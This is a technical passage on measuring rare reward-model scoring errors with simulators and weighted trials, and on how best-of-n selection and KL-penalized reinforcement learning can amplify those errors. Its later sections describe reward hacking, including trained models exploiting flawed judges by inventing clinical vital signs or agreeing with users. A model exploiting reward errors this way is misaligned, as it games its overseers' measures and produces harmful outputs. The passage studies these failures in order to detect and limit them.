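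Even with a very good simulator, the estimate still needs real events. Suppose the true rate is 3.4 per million, and the simulator reproduces 90% of the real scoring errors and adds no false ones. The squared correlation is then about 0.9. With unlimited simulation, getting the relative error down to 10% would still take about 2.9 million real runs, compared with 29 million without the simulator.

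Pairs of real and simulated trajectories are more practical for estimating the conditional miss rate, because misses are not rare among dangerous trajectories (10.7%). The tester could reconstruct recorded crashes in the simulator and compare the reward model's verdicts on the real and simulated footage. If those verdicts had a correlation of 0.9, a relative error of 10% would require about 160 real dangerous trajectories instead of 830. This calculation again assumes unlimited simulations, and the recorded crashes would have to be a representative sample.

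The tester can also reconstruct ordinary drives in the simulator, which requires no crashes. If the reward model scores the real and rendered versions differently, the simulator's images are affecting the scores. This comparison would not cover features that appear only in dangerous scenes.

### Weighted trials on real robots

Another way to avoid a simulator's dynamics and graphics is to run importance sampling on physical hardware. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They base the proposal distribution on scores from a learned criticality model, a network that estimates how likely a situation is to end in failure.

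In the physical test, a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The researchers trained the criticality model on 99 labeled trials, then ran 50 weighted trials with each policy. The estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy (95% interval 6.22% to 16.72%) and 3.72% for the improved system (1.31% to 6.63%).

The 50 weights had an effective sample size of only 12.44, which He and colleagues take as a sign of imprecision. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of settings and from the criticality model. Fifty trials can measure a rate of several percent in this way, but measuring a rate of a few per million would require a far better proposal or many more trials.

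They used the same method in simulation for a four-legged robot crossing uneven ground. From about 120,000 weighted runs per policy, they estimated failure rates of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one. The weighted sample contained at least 681 failures of the original policy, compared with the roughly 43 that random sampling would have produced.

Physical trials remove errors in dynamics and sensor input, but the assumed frequency of each situation can still be wrong. The weights make the sample represent a pool of candidate situations chosen by the researchers, who caution that this pool may not match the conditions a deployed robot would meet. A tester who used such trials to evaluate a reward model would score the real footage and label each outcome, but would still need evidence of how common each situation is.

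### What testing left unresolved at Waymo

Two recalls by Waymo in 2026 show how problems can remain after extensive testing and millions of miles of service.

The first recall covered 3,791 vehicles and concerned flooded roads. On April 20, an empty Waymo car encountered deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and caused no injuries.

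The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event on April 11 and five on April 19, all in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the notice, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

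Both notices have a blank cause field and no mention of simulation, training or a reward model, so they don't establish whether Waymo's simulator lacked such scenes, made them too rare, or reproduced them well. But the tests before these events had not led Waymo to prevent this behavior. In the flood case, the car detected the water and still entered it, so a simulation that checked only whether the car detected floods would have missed the problem.

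Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, and several cars may have met the same closure. If all 13 events were independent, a rate estimated from them would have a relative error of about 28%. If each day's events had a common source, there were only three independent occurrences, and the relative error would be closer to 58%. A simulator that draws each drive independently would leave out this clustering.

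Waymo first responded to both problems by restricting where and when its cars drove. For floods, it stopped them from driving in conditions where they were more likely to meet water on faster roads, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the notice in May. For construction zones, it suspended freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25. Such restrictions change the base distribution, so an error rate measured earlier no longer applies to the cars in service. They can also reduce the need to simulate a hazard that the developer cannot yet model well.

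Events from service can also test a simulator. The developer can try to recreate each event and calculate its probability in the simulator. If the simulator cannot produce an event, every rate estimated with it omits that event. The developer can also compare the number of scoring errors with the simulator's prediction, though only after deployment. In the braking example, a fleet with a million braking events a day would have about 21 scoring errors a day instead of the predicted 3.4, so one day of complete and accurate labels would be enough to reveal the wrong standard deviation.

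## From an error rate to the behavior of a policy trained on the reward

An estimated joint error rate applies only to the policy that produced the trajectories, and selecting or training for high scores changes that policy. A tiny error rate stays tiny only if this change cannot shift the policy far toward those errors.

### Picking the best of n trajectories

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n trajectories from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. That one can be a scoring error only if at least one of the n is. Each is an error with probability p, the joint error rate, so:

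P(the kept trajectory is a scoring error) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

If scoring errors always outscore everything else, the developer keeps one whenever one occurs, and the first inequality becomes an equality. In the braking example, p is 3.40 per million, so a developer who simulates 1,000 braking events and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a scoring error at most 0.34% of the time, which is 1,000 times the original rate.

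Using the bound requires a good estimate of p. If a test of 10,000 trajectories finds no errors, we can only conclude that p is below about 3 in 10,000, so for n = 1,000 the bound is about 30%.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because a dangerous output with an acceptable score can still lose to a higher-scoring output. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n selects each output. If no single output is common, the formula implies that an output that outscores a share u of all outputs becomes about n × u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 1,000, an error that outscores 99.9% of outputs becomes 368 times as likely, but one that outscores only 99% becomes about 1/23 as likely. Only errors in the top 0.7% of scores become more likely, so a tester who knows n can estimate the rate of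 those errors separately.

Selection also multiplies the error rate less when errors cluster on a few prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 leads to a scoring error 10% of the time and the others never do. The joint error rate is 10 per million, and np is 1% for n = 1,000. But the developer picks a separate winner for each prompt, so at most one winner in 10,000 (0.01%) can be an error.

A developer who knows only the reward model's mean squared error ε² gets a weaker guarantee. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss from trusting a flawed reward model can grow as √(nε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 3.4 per million, this is 5.8% of the reward range for n = 1,000. It is larger than 0.34% because the same mean squared error could come from smaller but more common errors.

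### From selection to reinforcement learning

The same argument works for any new policy. Let k be the largest ratio between a scoring error's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base distribution. Adding up over all scoring errors gives:

joint error rate under the new policy ≤ k × p

For best-of-n sampling, k is at most n. Another way to limit k is quantilization, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as picking a random good-enough action instead of the best one. Picking at random from the top 1% of trajectories makes each at most 100 times as likely, which limits the error rate in the braking example to 340 per million. *Embedded Agency* also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error this approach relies on, and rare-event sampling can supply part of the answer.

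Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original one. This divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, taken over the new policy's trajectories. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is:

new probability of τ ∝ base probability of τ × exp(R(τ)/β)

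Suppose that scoring errors in the braking example get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0.5. Weakening the penalty then has a drastic effect:

| β | Increase in the odds of a scoring error | Scoring errors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148-fold | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 22,000-fold | 7.0% |
| 0.025 | 490 million-fold | 99.9% |

A cap on the average divergence is weaker than a cap on the ratio, because a policy can make a few trajectories much more likely and barely change the rest. Raising the share of scoring errors from 3.4 per million to 1% takes a divergence of only 0.07. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-1,000 sampling produces scoring errors at most 0.34% of the time, but another policy with a divergence of 5.9 could produce them 52% of the time.

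The size of the reward matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's rewards have a heavy tail (extreme values are not very rare), some policies get arbitrarily high reward with a divergence from the base policy close to zero. Such a policy may be no better than the base policy by the true objective. But if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty on divergence makes true quality rise without limit.

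The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about gibberish, but exploiting errors that occur a few times per million requires far less divergence. They also doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A tester should therefore record the score of each mis-scored output, not just that it passed the threshold.

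Huang and colleagues propose a stricter penalty based on the average squared ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps every ratio below roughly 1/β, whereas the KL penalty allows ratios up to exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, those limits are about 10 and 22,000. In their tests on school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

### Why low average error does not guarantee a good policy

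Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what happens when training has no useful limit on the ratio. They measure a policy by its regret, the share of the achievable return that it gives up:

regret = (best possible return − policy's return) / (best possible return − worst possible return)

Return means total true reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to an optimized policy with low regret.

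Their positive result is that any distribution that gives some probability to every action in every situation is safe, provided the average error is small enough. The required error is usually out of reach, because it shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action. For a one-step task with a single prompt, their condition becomes:

average error, as a share of the reward range < (probability of the rarest response) × (tolerated regret) / √2

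If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer tolerates a regret of 10%, the average error has to be below 7 parts in 100 million. The condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so no proof could relax it by more than that factor.

The negative result shows that for any fixed average error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The proof takes a bad policy whose behavior is rare in the data and constructs a reward model that gives that behavior the highest reward but is correct everywhere else. The average error stays low because the behavior is rare, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Similarly, the reward model in the braking example is wrong only 3.4 times per million, but if a policy always provoked braking beyond 4.5, its behavior would be dangerous and the reward model would accept it every time.

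In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can phrase a harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. If there are 100 separate harmful styles, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any dataset, however large, so a reward model with an average error of 1% could reward that style. The paper also proves a version of the result for training with a KL penalty.

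These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and does not settle how often this failure occurs in practice. The results rule out a guarantee based on average error alone, but they do not show that a particular policy will fail.

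### Errors that training never reaches

Fluri and colleagues assume that training finds the optimal policy for the learned reward. In practice, training starts from an existing policy and stops long before reaching the optimal one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a study from April 2026, examines what happens during training with policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for training language models.

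In the simplest version of its theory, where outputs have no features in common, an output y gains or loses ground at this rate:

probability of y × (reward of y − policy's current average reward)

A scoring error that lets an output pass the threshold is usually harmless if the output still scores below the policy's average, because training makes such outputs less common. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect at first. With the same reward, training pushes an output that occurs 10% of the time about 29,000 times as strongly as one that occurs 3.4 times per million.

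Some errors even help training. Suppose the best output is rare and has a reward of 1, while a mediocre output is common and has a reward of 0.8. With correct rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a low reward, the policy moves directly to the best one. A dangerous scoring error cannot help this way, because it gives bad behavior a high score rather than giving mediocre behavior a low one. If the bad behavior is common at the start, even a middling score for it can slow training.

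Rarity protects the policy from reward errors only temporarily. The study proves that errors on a set of outputs barely change the trained policy if the set's initial probability is small enough, but the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time. In the proof's units, where the largest reward error and the length of the longest feature vector are both 1, errors on a set that initially makes up 3.4 outputs per million change the policy by at most 1% up to time 0.87. If the set is a thousand times rarer, the guarantee extends only to time 1.56.

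The guarantee lasts so briefly because outputs can share features. Training that rewards one response also raises the probability of similar ones, so a policy can move toward an error it has never produced. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy, so it cannot be used to predict how long a real language model will stay away from its reward model's errors.

The study uses these ideas to improve the ranking accuracy metric. Its harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model scores the worse response below the initial policy's average for that prompt. If the average is 0.6, scoring a bad response 0.4 and a good one 0.3 is not a mistake, but scoring them 0.8 and 0.7 is.

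The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the true objective. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the best policies, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so harmless errors on rare outputs do not seem to be the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly. Rare dangerous pairs barely affect either kind of accuracy.

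### When to measure again

Errors that start at a few percent can grow quickly. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes using a judge that rewarded complete documentation. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised its instructions using eight labeled notes from the original model, but 128 training updates still raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. In a second test, which calculated the optimal policy directly instead of training it, a judge that favored agreement with the user raised the share of questions answered wrongly from 3.1% to 37.7%. Neither test shows what happens to errors that start at a few per million.

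The researchers fixed this by choosing the labeled examples differently. They first optimized a trial policy against the flawed judge, then sampled from it in a way that favored its less likely outputs. Eight notes chosen this way were enough to keep the share of heavily invented notes at 1.0% after training. In the second test, finding all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. A tester can likewise train a trial policy before the real run and use it as one of several proposals, because it shows where optimization is likely to lead.

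During training, the developer should re-estimate both the joint error rate and the conditional miss rate under the current policy, because one can rise while the other falls. This happened in most of the runs in which Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward.

The bound k × p helps decide when to do this. If the developer can tolerate 100 scoring errors per million and the base rate is 3.4 per million, the old estimate is sufficient only while no scoring error has become more than 29 times as likely. For a language model, the developer can calculate how much each stored error's probability has changed by running both versions of the model on its text. A large increase is a reason to measure again, but a small one is weaker evidence that the old estimate still holds, because the policy may have moved toward errors that the old sample does not contain. The developer should also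 re-estimate the rates each time the KL divergence grows by a set amount, and again before release.

Developers also need a new estimate each time they retrain the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports that developers are moving from fixed reward models to ones they update alongside the policy. If so, they will need new estimates more often.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's calibration continuously while training a small model on mathematics problems. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that a response was correct, and they checked this probability against the answer key for all 25,600 responses generated in training. The judge stayed fairly well calibrated in the main run. In a run restricted to hard problems, it gave an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. An answer key makes such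 checks easy, but at a rate of 3.4 scoring errors per million, 25,600 ordinary samples would contain only about 0.09 errors on average.

### Why old samples stop working

If the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, a tester can reweight the old samples, as with corrected simulator frequencies, instead of running new simulations and collecting new labels. In the braking example, when the policy moves the mean of x to 1, the 510 samples from the proposal centered at 4.5 still estimate the new rate of 233 per million with a relative error of about 9%.

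Reweighting fails once the policy has moved far in many dimensions. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, it takes about exp(L) samples, where L is now the KL divergence of the new policy's scoring errors from the old sampling distribution. If the two differ by an average of only 0.04 per token, L is 20 for a 500-token response, and the tester needs about 490 million old samples. L can also be finite when the variance is infinite, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, because averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the influence of the largest ones.

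Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, encountered this variance when they reweighted old preference labels to retrain a reward model for a changed policy. They controlled it by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In one comparison, the full method raised a summarization model's win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, but measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one alone raised it to 67.5%. Nearly equal weights may be good enough for training, but an error rate estimated with them would stay close to the old policy's rate.

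The tester therefore has to build a new proposal around the current policy, for example by altering a copy of the current language model, then draw fresh trajectories from that proposal and label them. The old scoring errors can still help fit the proposal, but the final estimate should not depend on them.
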